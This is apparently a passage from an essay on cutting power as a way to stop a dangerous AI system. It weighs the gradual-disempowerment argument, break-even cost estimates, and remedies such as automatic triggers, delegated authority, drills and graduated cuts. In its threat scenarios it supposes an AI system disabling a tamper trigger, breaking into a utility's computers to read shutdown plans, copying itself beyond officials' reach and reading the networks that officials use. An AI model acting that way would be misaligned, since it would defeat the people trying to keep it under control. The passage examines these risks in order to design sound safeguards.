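*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of AI without a sudden escape. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI does more of the work, they need people less. A firm that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't, and people have less reason to learn skills that they expect machines to take over. The companies that profit can then use their money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

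This argument is about gradual economic and political change, not power cuts, but it suggests why a shutdown could become harder to order. C rises as more services need AI to operate, and becomes harder to reduce as fewer people know how to do the work without it. Those who would lose most from a shutdown also gain more influence over the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the result as an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but no workable alternative to it.

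If dependence doubled the cost of a regional cut to $24 billion, the break-even probability p\* for a $1 trillion threat would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. But a system that runs more of the economy can also do more damage, so the loss L might double too, which would keep p\* at 2.4%. Dependence therefore makes a cut harder to justify mainly when people rely on harmless AI services that would stop along with the dangerous one.

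One reply is that governments have accepted enormous costs before. Japan kept most of its reactors off for years. In spring 2020, many governments closed much of their economies to slow COVID-19, and British output fell by about a fifth in April alone. These cases show that a high C does not make a halt impossible. But the danger was obvious in each case, and Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depended on the workers and voters they were protecting.

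A second reply is that officials rarely need to stop all AI at once. In June 2026, the American government had one company withdraw its newest models while the company's other models kept running. This is a good precedent for a narrow cut, but it shows little about how dependence would affect such a decision, because few customers relied on the withdrawn models yet.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because developers interrupted their own work several times in 2026, though they never interrupted a service that customers relied on.

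The argument is convincing about the direction of change, but it does not show that shutdown must become impossible. Much depends on whether organisations keep a way to work without the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who retain the necessary skills, and tested procedures for switching over.

### Remedies and how they could go wrong

Gruetzemacher's main remedy is resilience, which means preparing so that a shutdown would do less harm. Leaders who expect the harm to be manageable are more likely to order a necessary cut, and others are more likely to believe that they would. If backup supplies halved the cost of a regional cut, the break-even probability for a $1 trillion threat would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. Because such preparations help in any blackout, people can support them without agreeing about AI. But less harmful cuts are also easier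 to abuse, as Iran's long internet shutdown showed.

Automatic triggers avoid the delay of a human decision. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and reactors shut down when readings leave a safe range. But triggers also misfire. If 86 AI campuses each had a trigger that misfired on one day in 10,000, about three campuses would lose power by mistake every year, at a cost of up to $326 million each. The same error rate for regional blackouts would cost nearly $38 billion a year. Automatic triggers are therefore sensible only for narrow cuts, and Gruetzemacher largely rules them out for widespread infrastructure shutdowns. He also wants a trigger to disconnect the system if anyone tampers with the trigger. This would stop an AI system from disabling the trigger, but it would also let a saboteur shut down a data centre by damaging one device.

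Delegating authority lets somebody close to the problem give the order, as the air traffic manager Ben Sliney did on 11 September 2001. But officials may use the power too broadly or for other purposes. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's criticism of the June 2026 order, that the government has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent legal standard for using it. A safer arrangement would let a junior official order only a short, narrow cut, which would lapse unless somebody more senior renewed it. Gruetzemacher also wants more severe steps to need higher approval. He suggests that operators may need standing instructions for a severe shutdown in case they cannot reach anyone in charge, but an attacker could exploit these by cutting the operators' communications.

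Rehearsal might have helped in Ohio, where operators had procedures for disconnecting customers but no practice in recognising when to use them. A drill can also show which hospitals depend on a building before anyone has to cut that building off. But a live test can cause the outage it simulates, and a tabletop exercise may miss a broken switch. Written plans and test results would also be useful to an AI system that had broken into the utility's computers.

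Graduated cuts limit the cost of a false alarm by starting with the cheapest measure that might work and becoming broader only if it fails. But the first cut warns an AI system that more are coming. In Ohio, the cut needed to prevent the blackout grew by at least half in 25 minutes, and a system that was copying itself could spread beyond officials' reach much faster. Officials could reduce this risk by preparing the second cut before making the first, using telephones and paper instead of any network the system might be able to read.
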